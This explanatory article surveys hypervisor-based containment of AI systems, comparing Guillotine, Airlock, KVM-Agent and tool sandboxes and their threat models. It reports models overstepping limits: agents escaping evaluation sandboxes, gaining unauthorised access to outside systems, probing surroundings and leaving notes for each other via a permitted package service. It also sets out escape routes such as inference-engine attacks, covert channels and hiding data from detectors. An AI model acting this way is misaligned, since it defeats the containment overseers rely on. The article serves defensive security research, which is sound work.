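# Hypervisor-based isolation for containing potentially malicious AI systems

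## Virtual machines, hypervisors and how an AI model is run

A hypervisor is a layer of software, supported by hardware, that runs other software inside virtual machines and controls that software's access to memory, processors and devices. Cloud providers use hypervisors to run many customers' programs on one physical computer without letting customers access each other's data. On a smaller scale, researchers have studied whether a hypervisor could also contain an AI system that is trying to escape. This work grew out of a long debate about "boxing" powerful AI. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) gave the idea a concrete technical form by describing a hypervisor designed solely for this purpose. Understanding that design requires some knowledge of how computers keep programs separate and how a data centre processes a question sent to a large model.

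### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A process is a running program together with the memory that the operating system has given it. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, which allocates memory and manages disks, network cards and other devices. To open a file, a process makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call, instead of accessing the disk directly, and the kernel allows or refuses the request. The kernel also keeps a page table for each process, which maps the addresses the program uses to locations in physical memory. If a physical location is missing from the table, the process has no address with which to reach it.

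A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes containers as a form of operating system virtualization combined with a way of packaging applications. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can allow a process to escape from any of them.

A virtual machine draws the line lower down. It has virtual processors, memory and devices of its own, and it runs a complete operating system, kernel included. The system inside is the guest; the machine and software that run it are the host. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel has still only taken over the guest, and needs a further flaw in the hypervisor, the virtual devices or the hardware to reach the host. (MicroVMs, which are virtual machines with very few virtual devices, and gVisor, which answers a container's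 system calls with a kernel of its own, are later variations on these two ideas.)

IBM built the first hypervisors in the 1960s to run several operating systems at once on an expensive mainframe. Its CP-40 system went into production use in January 1967. The name came a few years later. "Supervisor" was an old word for a kernel, and a hypervisor supervises the supervisors. Type 1 hypervisors run directly on the hardware and Type 2 hypervisors run on top of an ordinary operating system, which affects what the machine's owner has to trust. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), a NIST guide, classifies everything inside a virtual machine as untrusted, including its kernel. It classifies the hardware and the hypervisor's own kernel as trusted, along with the whole host operating system for Type 2.

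In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg defined a virtual machine as "an efficient, isolated duplicate of the real machine", which is now the standard definition. They set three requirements for the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines. Equivalence means that a program should have the same effect as it would on the bare hardware, apart from differences in timing and in the availability of resources such as memory. Resource control means that a program cannot access anything the hypervisor has not explicitly allocated to it, and that the hypervisor can take back what it has allocated. Efficiency means that the real processor executes most of the program's instructions directly, which rules out software that imitates a processor one instruction at a time.

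Popek and Goldberg also worked out when a computer can meet these requirements. Their model gives the machine a state S = (E, M, P, R), where E is the contents of memory, M the processor's mode (supervisor or user), P the position in the program, and R a register holding the start and size of the memory the program may use. An instruction is a function from one state to another. It is *privileged* if it traps in user mode, which means the processor stops it and passes control to supervisor software, but does not trap in supervisor mode. It is *sensitive* if it can change M or R without trapping, or if its result depends on M or on where in real memory the program sits. They proved that a conventional machine of that generation can support a hypervisor if every sensitive instruction is also privileged. Any instruction that could disturb the hypervisor's control, or give different results under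 it, then traps, while the rest, which are the majority, run at full speed.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so hypervisors could still be built for the processors in ordinary PCs and servers, which did not meet it. Intel's Pentium, for example, had 18 instructions that were sensitive but did not trap. Hypervisors for such machines had to find those instructions in the guest's code and replace them as it ran, until Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtualization in 2005 and 2006.

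The 1974 model has two gaps that matter when the guest is hostile. It omits input and output devices, through which a program reaches the outside world, and its definition of equivalence allows differences in timing, which a program can measure.

### How the processor enforces the boundary

Modern processors enforce the boundary around a virtual machine by restricting the instructions it can execute, the memory it can address, and the devices it can use.

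According to Chandramouli, the processor handles instructions with a root mode for the hypervisor and a less powerful non-root mode for guests, each with its own four privilege levels. The guest's kernel runs at the top level of non-root mode, where an unmodified operating system works normally. When the guest issues an instruction that needs the hypervisor's authority, the processor suspends the guest, saves its registers in a control structure, switches to root mode and starts the hypervisor. The hypervisor checks what the guest attempted, carries out a safe version of it or refuses, and resumes the guest. Because the hardware catches these instructions, the hypervisor no longer needs code to find them, which reduces the amount of privileged code that could contain errors.

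When a guest uses a memory address, the processor translates it twice. Suppose a program in the guest reads address 5,000. The guest's own page table turns this into, say, 80,000, which the guest's kernel treats as a physical address. A second table, which belongs to the hypervisor, turns 80,000 into 2,080,000, the real location in the host's memory. An attacker who fully controls the guest's kernel can rewrite the guest's table but not the hypervisor's, so the guest can reach only memory that the hypervisor's table lists. An address with no entry in that table causes a trap. *"H" Extension for Hypervisor Support, Version 1.0*, part of the specification for the open RISC-V family of processors, defines a setting called V, which is 1 when a guest is running and two-stage translation is active, and 0 when two-stage translation is off. Before processors could do both lookups themselves, hypervisors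 maintained a combined table in software, and an error there could expose the memory of the hypervisor or of other guests.

Neither mechanism covers devices. Network cards, disk controllers and GPUs can read and write main memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. These transfers bypass the processor's page tables, so a guest that controlled such a device could use it to overwrite the hypervisor. The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this. It sits between the devices and main memory, translates the addresses that each device uses, and blocks any transfer outside the region that the hypervisor has assigned. Chandramouli requires an IOMMU wherever a guest has a memory-accessing device to itself. On many machines it is turned on by a firmware setting, which an administrator can forget to enable.

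Instead of giving the guest a real device, the hypervisor can imitate one in software or offer a simplified artificial device. The guest's requests then pass through code on the hypervisor's side, which slows them down and gives the guest more code to attack. Chandramouli uses "VM escape" for a guest breaking through to memory or storage it has no right to access, and says the likely causes are design flaws in the hypervisor and bad device drivers.

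### How a large model is served

A large language model is stored on disk mostly as a collection of numbers called weights. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. To run a model, its operator loads the weights into the memory of GPUs, processors that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. A model of this size needs several GPUs working together.

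The GPUs do most of the computation, but ordinary processors (CPUs) run the rest of the service. Mickens and colleagues describe a service in which requests arrive in queues and CPUs spread them over the GPUs, often with several copies of the same model running. The CPUs copy each request from main memory to GPU memory and bring the response back. They also manage caches in GPU memory that hold intermediate results for the text so far, so the GPUs don't have to recompute them. If the service looks up documents to supplement a question, the CPUs handle that too. The inference stack is all the hardware and software involved in turning an input into an output.

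The model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The GPUs pass the input through the weights and produce a score for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The weights are data, and they do not determine which machine instructions the processors execute during this cycle. The same program multiplies them whatever text the model produces.

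Models act on the world through another program, called the agent loop. It sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions the reply specifies. For example, a coding agent's reply might contain a command to run a test. The loop runs the test, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times for one task. Operators usually execute such commands in a restricted environment, called the tool sandbox. When the loop runs a program that the model wrote, that program executes on a real processor, so everything above about traps, page tables and devices applies to it. A hypervisor could therefore enclose the tool sandbox, the inference stack, or both.

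### From the confinement problem to the AI box

As early as 1973, Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. The most obvious leaks occur when the program remembers the data until its owner calls it, writes them to a file in the owner's directory, or sends the owner a message. Less obviously, the bill for the service can carry a few bits or tens of bits about the customer's data, since the owner has to see a copy. Two programs can also signal to each other by opening and closing files, and a program can signal by slowing the whole system down, which is one of the unintended paths that Lampson named covert channels.

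Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program, and he rejects it as impractical. His more usable rules let a confined program call only programs that are trusted or also confined, and require the caller to determine in advance whatever the program sends through legitimate or covert channels. This requirement is reasonable for a bill, because a customer can work out the price beforehand, but it fits a language model badly, because users ask for answers they cannot work out beforehand. A hypervisor can record and filter a model's output, but it cannot block all output without making the service useless. Lampson also assumed that a confined program keeps no information between calls. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in service, but an agent loop can save notes and files for later calls.

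The idea of confining an intelligent program has a separate history, mostly among philosophers and AI researchers. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once a machine surpassed human reasoning, and later writers asked whether people could keep such a machine in an "AI box" that limits what it can learn and do. Much of the doubt was about the people outside the box, and Eliezer Yudkowsky ran an informal experiment in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. The results suggested that human gatekeepers are a weak point. Vernor Vinge thought confinement impractical in the long run. Nick Bostrom was more hopeful and suggested tripwires that would shut a system down if it behaved dangerously.

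Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, brought this debate closer to practical computer security. They agreed that containment is not a long-term solution and proposed using it to test a system before anyone relies on it. They reviewed the available tools, including virtual machines, operating-system sandboxes and physical disconnection, and found none whose developers had this threat in mind. They also searched public records of software flaws and found critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they checked. This is good evidence that such products keep having vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence for their further view that none of these products will ever contain an intelligence greater than ours, which past bugs cannot settle.

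Babcock and colleagues' guidelines sort containment by how much cost and inconvenience researchers would accept. Light containment is cheap and convenient, and includes hardware virtualization and firewalls. Medium containment, which might include specialized hardware, keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment has to hold even if the AI can find every theoretically possible exploit, and might limit the AI's output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. Babcock and colleagues doubted that light measures would be enough for a superintelligent system. They also expected problems with GPUs, because GPU drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. They advised combining and adapting existing tools, since building another sandbox from scratch seemed premature.

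Guillotine instead starts from new hardware. James Mickens and Sarah Radway of Harvard and Ravi Netravali of Princeton wrote it for HotOS 2025, a workshop on operating systems research, and to their knowledge it is the first work to describe AI confinement in detail at the level of computer systems. The design has four layers. A software hypervisor handles the model's requests to devices. Beneath it, a changed processor microarchitecture puts the hypervisor and the model on separate cores. Physical fail-safes range from disconnecting cables to flooding the data centre, and regulation would require potentially dangerous models to run on such a system. Mickens and colleagues present a design, with no prototype or measurements. They call their discussion of harms and defences speculative because the kind of AI they want to contain did not exist when they wrote.

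## What is isolated, and what the attacker is assumed to be able to do

The phrase "AI sandbox" covers two different designs. Guillotine isolates the inference stack, the software that runs the model. Most agent products isolate only the tool sandbox, which executes the commands a model requests. In these products the model runs elsewhere, often on another company's servers, so even perfect isolation of the tool sandbox would not secure the inference stack.

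### Where the boundary goes

*Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Guillotine, describes a typical commercial service. An internet-facing gateway checks each customer's identity and passes requests to the agent loop. An inference engine holds the weights and computes each token, and tool servers connect the model to resources such as code repositories or a Python interpreter. In the paper's example, code that the model writes runs in gVisor or a microVM, which the operator discards when the job finishes. Everything else runs in ordinary containers, including the inference engine, which can use the GPU but cannot open connections to the outside. Two popular engines, vLLM and llama.cpp, add no operating-system isolation of their own, and their documentation leaves it to the operator.

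This arrangement is sensible because the engine is known software with many users, while nobody has reviewed a program the model just wrote. The arrangement does assume that the danger lies mainly in the new code. Guillotine instead puts the processor cores that run the inference software inside the boundary, and it has no separate place to run programs the model writes. If the model sends its commands through a network port to another machine, that machine needs its own isolation.

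One hypervisor can also contain both the agent loop and the model. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) presents KVM-Agent, which gives a coding agent a complete Ubuntu virtual machine and full administrator rights inside it. The agent loop runs in the guest, and the user can choose to run an open-weight model there too. This version runs the model only on the CPU, which in practice limits it to small models.

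### Moving Claude Cowork's agent loop

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, reads and edits files in a folder the user picks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code, its product for programmers, originally asked users to approve risky commands, but they approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Office workers would be less able to judge a command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary for Cowork that did not depend on the user.

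The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The guest could access only the chosen folder and a settings folder on the computer, and the user's credentials stayed outside the guest. The agent loop also ran in the guest, as an unprivileged user, so no program outside the guest could exempt a command from the restrictions. Claude Code, by contrast, has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to enforce the restrictions for each command. A persuasive malicious instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without them.

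Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine made it unreliable, because if the virtual machine failed to start, the loop failed too and the user had no working program. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the guest, so that Claude can still answer and help find the fault. It also moved out the local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software on the computer. They had been hard to audit inside the guest and tended to break when the virtual machine changed, and some of them had to run on the host because they worked with databases there.

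Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to any code the agent executes. This is right for that code, but the loop now handles the model's output directly on the user's computer, so a bug that would once have given an attacker control of the guest could now expose the host. The guarantee about exceptions is also weaker, because it now depends on how Anthropic wrote the loop rather than on where the loop runs. The local tool servers are now treated like any other software the user installs.

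Neither version contained the model, because Cowork calls it over the network. The redesign seems a reasonable trade for a consumer product that has to keep working. A system for holding a hostile AI should probably stop instead when its isolation fails. Guillotine, for example, goes offline if its hypervisor encounters an unexpected error.

The virtual machine also had a drawback that Anthropic had missed. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside the guest, so their administrators have to rely on logs they collect afterwards. A hypervisor for a hostile guest needs a better way to inspect the guest while it runs.

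### Can a model study its own hypervisor?

Mickens and colleagues worry that a malicious model would study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it, then use what it learns to escape. This is a main reason for giving the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores. If a model cannot study them, much of the special hardware is unnecessary.

There is a good argument that a model cannot spy on the hypervisor through a shared cache just by producing tokens. To do so, a program has to choose which memory to touch and then time the access. The model's weights are only data for the inference engine, a fixed program whose programmers chose the instructions that run. The calculation that produces a token does not read a clock, and the model cannot add an instruction that would. Some models use different subsets of their weights for different tokens, so the text slightly influences which memory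 the hardware reads, but the model still cannot time the result. In today's systems, the "model code" that Mickens and colleagues place on the model cores is this same engine, so a hostile model would first need a way to run code of its own choosing.

The simplest way for an AI system to get its code executed is for the operator to run it. Coding agents constantly write programs, which run on real processors that have clocks. These programs can also learn a good deal about their environment by querying it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running such code. In the one that used ordinary containers, a routine query returned the exact version of the host's kernel. The three microVM products returned the version of the guest's own kernel, and gVisor returned an artificial one. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a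 task.

The premise is therefore true for the tool sandbox. It applies to the inference stack only if the two share hardware, because timing the caches of one machine reveals nothing about a hypervisor on another. An operator can remove much of the risk by keeping model-written code off the machines that hold the weights.

A model might also take over the software that reads its output. The engine turns tokens back into text and looks for tool requests in it, and the agent loop interprets those requests. An error in this code could let carefully chosen text trigger actions the programmers never intended. Radway and colleagues point out that every inference stack has an engine, so a model can always try to attack it, even without tools. They report that models could often identify the engine running them, and that a chain of attacks starting in the engine could end in control of the physical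 machine. However, they chose old components with known flaws, instructed the models to misbehave and simulated the last step. Their demonstration makes the route credible but does not show how often a model would find it unaided in an up-to-date system.

Flaws of this kind are common. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software related to language models. The largest group was injection flaws, where a program runs data as if it were commands or code. The study found no programming weakness unique to language models, so the usual remedies should help. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which describes a system for isolating users' data, also treats the serving software as possibly malicious, although it focuses mainly on outside attackers and buggy code.

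The best reason for putting a hypervisor around the inference stack is that a model could take control of the engine. It could then choose instructions and read clocks like any other program, and the argument about fixed arithmetic would no longer apply. How much an operator should spend on separate cores therefore depends partly on how likely the engine is to have flaws that allow this.

Models also help to build and run the systems around them. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that it would have refused to do so a year earlier. A model that writes part of an inference engine or a hypervisor has already seen the source code, so it doesn't need to study the software from inside, and it could leave a weakness for a later model to use. A stronger boundary around the running model would do little to prevent this, so operators would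 have to control who can change the trusted software and check the changes carefully.

An attacker who controls the system that manages virtual machines may not need to break the hypervisor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines.

### Guillotine's assumptions

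The attacker in Guillotine is a deployed model that has finished training. It receives inputs from users, fetches others itself, and sends outputs to networks, storage, GPUs or physical machinery such as industrial equipment. Mickens and colleagues want to stop it from escaping, whether through malice or by accident. Including accidents makes sense because limits on what a model can reach don't depend on what it intends.

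Guillotine assumes that the software hypervisor, the special processors and the physical safeguards can be trusted. It makes the same assumption about the detector, which examines the model's behaviour and decides whether the model has become dangerous. The paper treats the detector as a black box, so Guillotine has to supply it with reliable observations and carry out its decisions. Trusting the detector is a large assumption, because even a hypervisor that worked perfectly would let a harmful message through if the detector approved it. The detector also has to read material that the model produced, so it could have the same kinds of flaw as an inference engine.

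Human administrators are only partly trusted, because a model might deceive or persuade some of them. At least five of the seven must agree before they can loosen the isolation. Technicians are also a risk, so Guillotine's processors resist tampering and show signs of it afterwards, and inspectors must look for extra hardware that a model might have persuaded someone to install.

Mickens and colleagues also name a danger missing from most security work, which is that a model could improve itself repeatedly in a runaway gain in intelligence. One defence is to stop a model core from creating or changing executable pages, which are blocks of memory that the processor will run as instructions. Guillotine hypervisors also refuse connections from each other, so that models cannot work together on improving themselves.

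These defences cover less than they appear to. The rule about pages stops new machine code, but an interpreter such as Python's can run a new program that is stored only as data. vLLM is a Python application, so a model core running it would already contain an interpreter. A model's abilities also lie mostly in its weights, which are data too. Mickens and colleagues do mention protecting the pages that hold weights, but when they list the hypervisor's powers over a model core, the only pages they include are executable ones. Refusing direct connections also would not stop two models from leaving messages for each other on a third computer that both can reach.

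### Other assumptions about the attacker

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) makes more pessimistic assumptions. It runs each agent in its own virtual machine and checks the agent's file and network requests in a second one, which the hardware protects from both the agent and the host. The table compares these assumptions with those behind Guillotine and two projects on tool sandboxes.

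| Work | Inside the boundary | What the attacker may control | Trusted parts | Not covered, or only partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickens and colleagues | The inference software | The model and its outputs | Hypervisor, special processors, physical safeguards, detector; administrators in part | Training |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | The agent loop and its tools | The guest, including its kernel, and possibly the host | Protective hardware and firmware, the checking virtual machine, the user's choice of policy | Physical attacks, denial of service, misuse of permitted services, some covert channels |
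| Nagashima | The agent loop, its tools and optionally a model | The guest, with full administrator rights | The user, the physical machine, the host and its hypervisor | Hypervisor flaws, side channels, theft of credentials inside the guest |
| Andronchik and Lokhmakov | Code that the model writes | The code in the sandbox | The operator's infrastructure | Attacks between customers, side channels, attacks on management systems, unpublished flaws |

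The main disagreement is over whether to trust the host. Nagashima trusts it, as do Andronchik and Lokhmakov and most users of virtual machines. Mickens and colleagues trust a hypervisor built for the purpose and keep physical shutdown in reserve in case it fails. Abdollahi and colleagues allow for a host that actively helps the agent, for instance because the agent has already broken into it. Their design instead depends on the processor maker's hardware and firmware, and on the second virtual machine. If an attacker took over that machine too, the rules would stop working, and only the log entries already stored elsewhere would remain reliable.

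KVM-Agent's default firewall blocks the guest from reaching other devices on the local network, but the firewall runs in the guest, where the agent is an administrator and can switch it off. Nagashima therefore advises users to enforce on the host any restriction that has to survive a takeover of the guest's kernel. The same applies to logs, because a hostile agent could rewrite any that were kept in its own virtual machine.

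Andronchik and Lokhmakov have the narrowest threat model: a single operator runs code it does not fully trust on infrastructure it does trust. This suits a study of how products behave with their default settings, but it excludes much of what a capable and hostile model would try, and they note that operators facing a different threat need different evidence. A good result in their comparison gives some reassurance about careless or mildly malicious code, but is much weaker evidence about an attacker that can find new flaws.

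### Training and evaluation

The serious incidents of 2026 mostly fell outside Guillotine's definition of the attacker, because the models were still in training or under evaluation. OpenAI reports that its models got past their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed further incidents in evaluations by outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and a later Anthropic review covered four incidents, all in evaluations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that another OpenAI agent reached the internet during training in September. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an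 era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a partial exception, in which a model showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use and the company paused access to it.

A better hypervisor would not have prevented all of these. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed, a configuration error left Claude connected to the open internet although it had been told it was in a simulation. A hypervisor enforces its settings even when they are wrong. But evaluations also depend most on isolation, since both companies ran these tests with some of their usual safeguards reduced or removed.

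Extending Guillotine to evaluations looks fairly easy, because a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, as they do in deployment. Training is harder because the software has to change the weights constantly, so a rule against writing to them cannot apply. The attacker may also get better with practice, since training can build the lesson of a failed attempt into the model. A deployed model with fixed weights would need notes or some other memory to build on its failures. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one training run, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. It also found that agents meant to work separately had shared what they learned.

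### Properties the isolation must have

Taking the more pessimistic of these assumptions together, the isolation needs the following properties.

- Every input and output must pass a check outside the guest that the guest cannot bypass, which is called complete mediation, because the attacker may control the guest's kernel and everything that runs on it.
- The guest must have no access to the hypervisor's private memory and must share as little processor hardware with it as possible, because code that the model writes can measure time.
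- The trusted computing base must be small enough for people to examine thoroughly, and operators must be able to confirm that a machine started with the version they examined, because models may have helped to write it.
- The boundary must cover the GPUs, because they do most of the model's computation and have direct access to main memory.
- The systems that create and manage virtual machines need as much protection as the hypervisor, because an attacker who controls them can go around it.
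- The isolation must hold between one guest and another as well as between guest and host, because copies of a model may cooperate.
- Operators must be able to observe the guest and shut it down without its cooperation, and no single person should be able to loosen the isolation, because a model may deceive the people in charge.
- These protections must apply during training and evaluation as well as after release, because a model may try to escape before anyone has decided whether it is safe to deploy.

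## Controlling every input and output

Complete mediation requires a designer to close every path around the check on the guest's inputs and outputs, and someone to decide what the check should let through. Guillotine deals thoroughly with the paths but leaves most of the decisions to other software. Airlock, a prototype from November 2026, has the user decide in advance by writing rules. Deciding well has proved harder than closing the paths. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures in 2026, agents or data got out by routes that people had left open, some by mistake and some on purpose. None of these routes depended on a hypervisor flaw.

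### A network request in Guillotine

The cores that run a model in Guillotine cannot contact a network card, a disk or a GPU. They share one region of memory with the hypervisor's cores, and every request for a device has to go through it. Suppose a model wants to fetch a web page. In the design that Mickens and colleagues describe, the request takes this route:

1. The model core writes the details of the request at an agreed place in the shared region.
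2. The model core writes to a separate address that stands for the network card. This sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core, which is a signal that makes a processor leave its current work and run a prepared routine.
3. The hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether it is reasonable.
4. If it is, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself and fetches the page.
5. The hypervisor core puts the page in the shared region and sends an interrupt back to the model core, which can then read it.

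The hypervisor handles both the request and the reply, so it can record, change or withhold either. Cloud providers often let guests bypass the hypervisor for speed. With a technique called SR-IOV, one physical network card appears as several, and a guest can use one of these directly. Guillotine forbids such direct access, including to GPUs, because the hypervisor could no longer monitor each exchange as it happened. The software on a model core handles events that stay inside that core, such as a timer going off or a division by zero, without involving the hypervisor.

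The address in step 2 belongs to a port, Guillotine's term for permission to use one particular device. The hypervisor grants and revokes ports, and a model cannot create its own. A model that needs the network but not the disk can have a port for a network card and nothing else. At one of the stricter isolation levels, the hypervisor blocks every port but leaves the model cores powered so it can still inspect the model's memory.

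A port is permission to use a device, but a network port on its own restricts very little, because a network card can reach any computer that the surrounding network allows. Any limit on which computers the model contacts has to come from the check in step 3 or from equipment outside the machine.

The model core can still write to the shared region after sending a request. If the hypervisor checked the address in the request and then read it again to make the connection, the model could change the address between the two reads. The usual remedy is to copy the request into the hypervisor's private memory before checking it, and then use only the copy. Mickens and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but anyone who built the system would have to address it.

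A hostile model might also try to disable the checks by sending interrupts so quickly that the hypervisor core has no time to do anything but answer them. Guillotine limits the interrupt rate with hardware in the hypervisor core's own interrupt controller, much as the iPhone does for its security processor. Software on the model core cannot turn the limit off.

### Identifying the model to other computers

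Guillotine requires its hypervisor to identify itself to the computers it connects to over a network. The hypervisor encrypts these connections with protocols such as TLS, the standard for secure websites, and presents a certificate that an AI regulator would issue. A field in the certificate marks the holder as a Guillotine hypervisor, so the other computer can detect that a potentially dangerous model may be behind a request and handle the request more cautiously.

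In an ordinary web connection, the server has to present a certificate, but the visitor presents one only if the server requests it. The warning would therefore have an effect only if websites started requesting certificates from visitors and the websites' software recognised the field.

The certificates also let Guillotine hypervisors recognise one another, which they need to do in order to refuse connections from each other.

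### What makes a request reasonable

Mickens and colleagues describe in detail how a request reaches the hypervisor core but say very little about how the core judges it. A program can easily confirm that the model holds the right port, that the request has a valid form and length, and that the destination is on an approved list, but these checks don't establish whether the content is harmful. For example, a coding agent's request to upload a 40-kilobyte file to a code repository could have the same port, size and destination whether the file contained the fix its user wanted, a fix with a deliberate weakness, or a compressed copy of private data.

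Guillotine's misbehaviour detector handles such questions. Mickens and colleagues suggest that a detector could look for suspicious prompts before they reach the model (input shielding) or remove problematic content from the model's responses (output sanitization). They expect the best method to depend on the model and what it interacts with. Guillotine's contribution is to ensure that the detector sees all the data and can alter it.

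Screening inputs and outputs is valuable, but a detector can judge only what it can interpret. A model could encrypt or disguise data before passing it to the hypervisor. The hypervisor could block everything it cannot interpret, but most useful work normally involves images and compressed files, which have plenty of room for hidden messages.

An operator can make the judgement easier by narrowing what the model can ask for. A port that accepted only a city name and returned a weather forecast would require almost no judgement, while one for general web access requires a great deal. Guillotine allows both kinds of port, so an installation's safety would depend heavily on its operator's choices.

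### Airlock

Airlock, a system from Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, avoids part of this problem by requiring rules before the agent starts. The user lists the network addresses the agent may contact and the files it may read or write, and supplies any passwords or keys it needs. Software then compares each request with the lists, so no part of the system has to guess at the agent's intentions.

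The agent runs in one virtual machine together with its tools and any further agents it starts. A second, the Airlock virtual machine, holds the rules, the credentials and the log. Both are confidential virtual machines, which means the hardware protects their memory from the host. The agent's machine has one virtual device for network connections and another for files, both of which the Airlock virtual machine serves. It has no network card or disk that it can use independently. Requests pass through memory that only these two machines can access. The processor's firmware enforces that restriction and carries signals between the machines without involving the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change this arrangement once it is set up.

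Airlock's design is close to Guillotine's scheme of shared memory, a signal and a trusted party that operates the device. The main difference is that Airlock uses a feature of Arm's processor architecture plus modified firmware, and does not need separate kinds of core.

When the agent tries to open a connection, a small program called the broker intercepts the attempt and forwards it to a supervisor in the Airlock virtual machine. The supervisor checks the destination and request type against the user's rules. If the rules allow the connection, the supervisor opens it from its own network card and relays the data. The broker and supervisor come from OpenShell, Nvidia's existing software for confining agents, which Abdollahi and colleagues split between the two machines.

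An agent that took complete control of its own virtual machine could delete the broker or forge its messages. It would gain little, because the supervisor treats everything that arrives as an untrusted request. The agent also never holds the real credentials. It has dummy ones, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in requests to approved addresses. (A badly designed website could still reveal a credential by repeating it in a reply, as Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge.)

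File access works similarly. The agent's entire file system is a directory on the Airlock virtual machine's disk, and a program there checks each request and refuses any path that leads outside the directory. To save time, the agent's kernel keeps copies of files it has read and collects several writes before passing them on. The program therefore checks only what crosses between the machines, and the log is not a full record of what the agent did inside its own machine.

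### What Airlock guarantees

As long as the hardware, firmware and Airlock virtual machine remain sound, Abdollahi and colleagues guarantee that the file and network rules stay in force even after the agent takes over its own kernel. The agent cannot read the stored credentials or alter the log, and the host cannot read or change what passes between the two machines.

Most of the evidence would survive even if the agent compromised the Airlock virtual machine, because Airlock copies its log to an external append-only ledger. Each new HTTPS connection must wait until the ledger has recorded it. Records of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups are sent in batches, so the agent could suppress only the last few seconds of those records.

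The ledger could also let an outside service, such as a booking website, verify that a request came from an agent confined by a genuine Airlock system under known rules. This identification would serve more to reassure the service, whereas Guillotine identifies its AI to warn other computers.

Airlock's protections exclude physical attacks and denial of service. Airlock also needs additional software to protect stored data from somebody who restores an older version of the disk. Mediation is not quite complete either, because the agent's machine still contacts the host when it reads the settings of its virtual devices. If the agent and host cooperated, they could encode information in those accesses or in their timing.

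Airlock does not cover the misuse of permitted services, which is the important exclusion for most operators. If the rules let an agent contact a website, Airlock does not evaluate what the agent does there. The effectiveness of the rules is limited by how well the user understands each address on the list, and users probably understand large web services poorly.

The prototype runs real agent software, and typical tasks took about 7% longer with it. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm feature at the time, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested the prototype's functions on an emulator and its speed on a development board without the protective hardware. Their experiments therefore support the claim that the design is practical, but the claim that it is secure depends on their analysis, which seems careful, and on hardware that was not yet commercially available.

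### Three failures

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations reached the internet through a service that their sandbox allowed them to use. OpenAI had set up the service to supply software packages so that sandboxes would not have to contact public sites for them. This is a normal precaution and a form of mediation, but the service needed its own internet access to download the packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, network controls had just blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect, but the permitted service still provided a route to the internet.

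The agents also used the package service to leave notes for one another, which a ban on direct connections like Guillotine's would not have prevented. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes. Agents that cannot complete a task by the intended means keep looking for other ways, so an impossible task makes them more likely to try to exploit any route they are permitted to use.

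Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had misused internet access left open by a configuration error. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often Claude misused an open connection when it had one, because the total includes runs whether or not they had one. The same type of error happened at Irregular, an outside company that tests models for OpenAI, in an environment that was supposed to be offline. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, points out that instructions to a model cannot compensate for weaknesses in the infrastructure around it.

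In the Claude Cowork failure, data left the virtual machine through a domain on the approved list. The failure did not involve a misconfiguration or a direct route to the open internet.

### A permitted destination includes everything behind it

Sandboxes commonly limit network access to a list of approved destinations, but these cases show why such lists allow more than they appear to. The filter restricts only the sandbox's own connections. If an agent can influence an approved service, it can also reach whatever that service can contact, and it can continue through any further services it can influence. In OpenAI's case, the filter governed only the connection from the sandbox to the package service. The package service could reach the internet, so in practice the agent could too.

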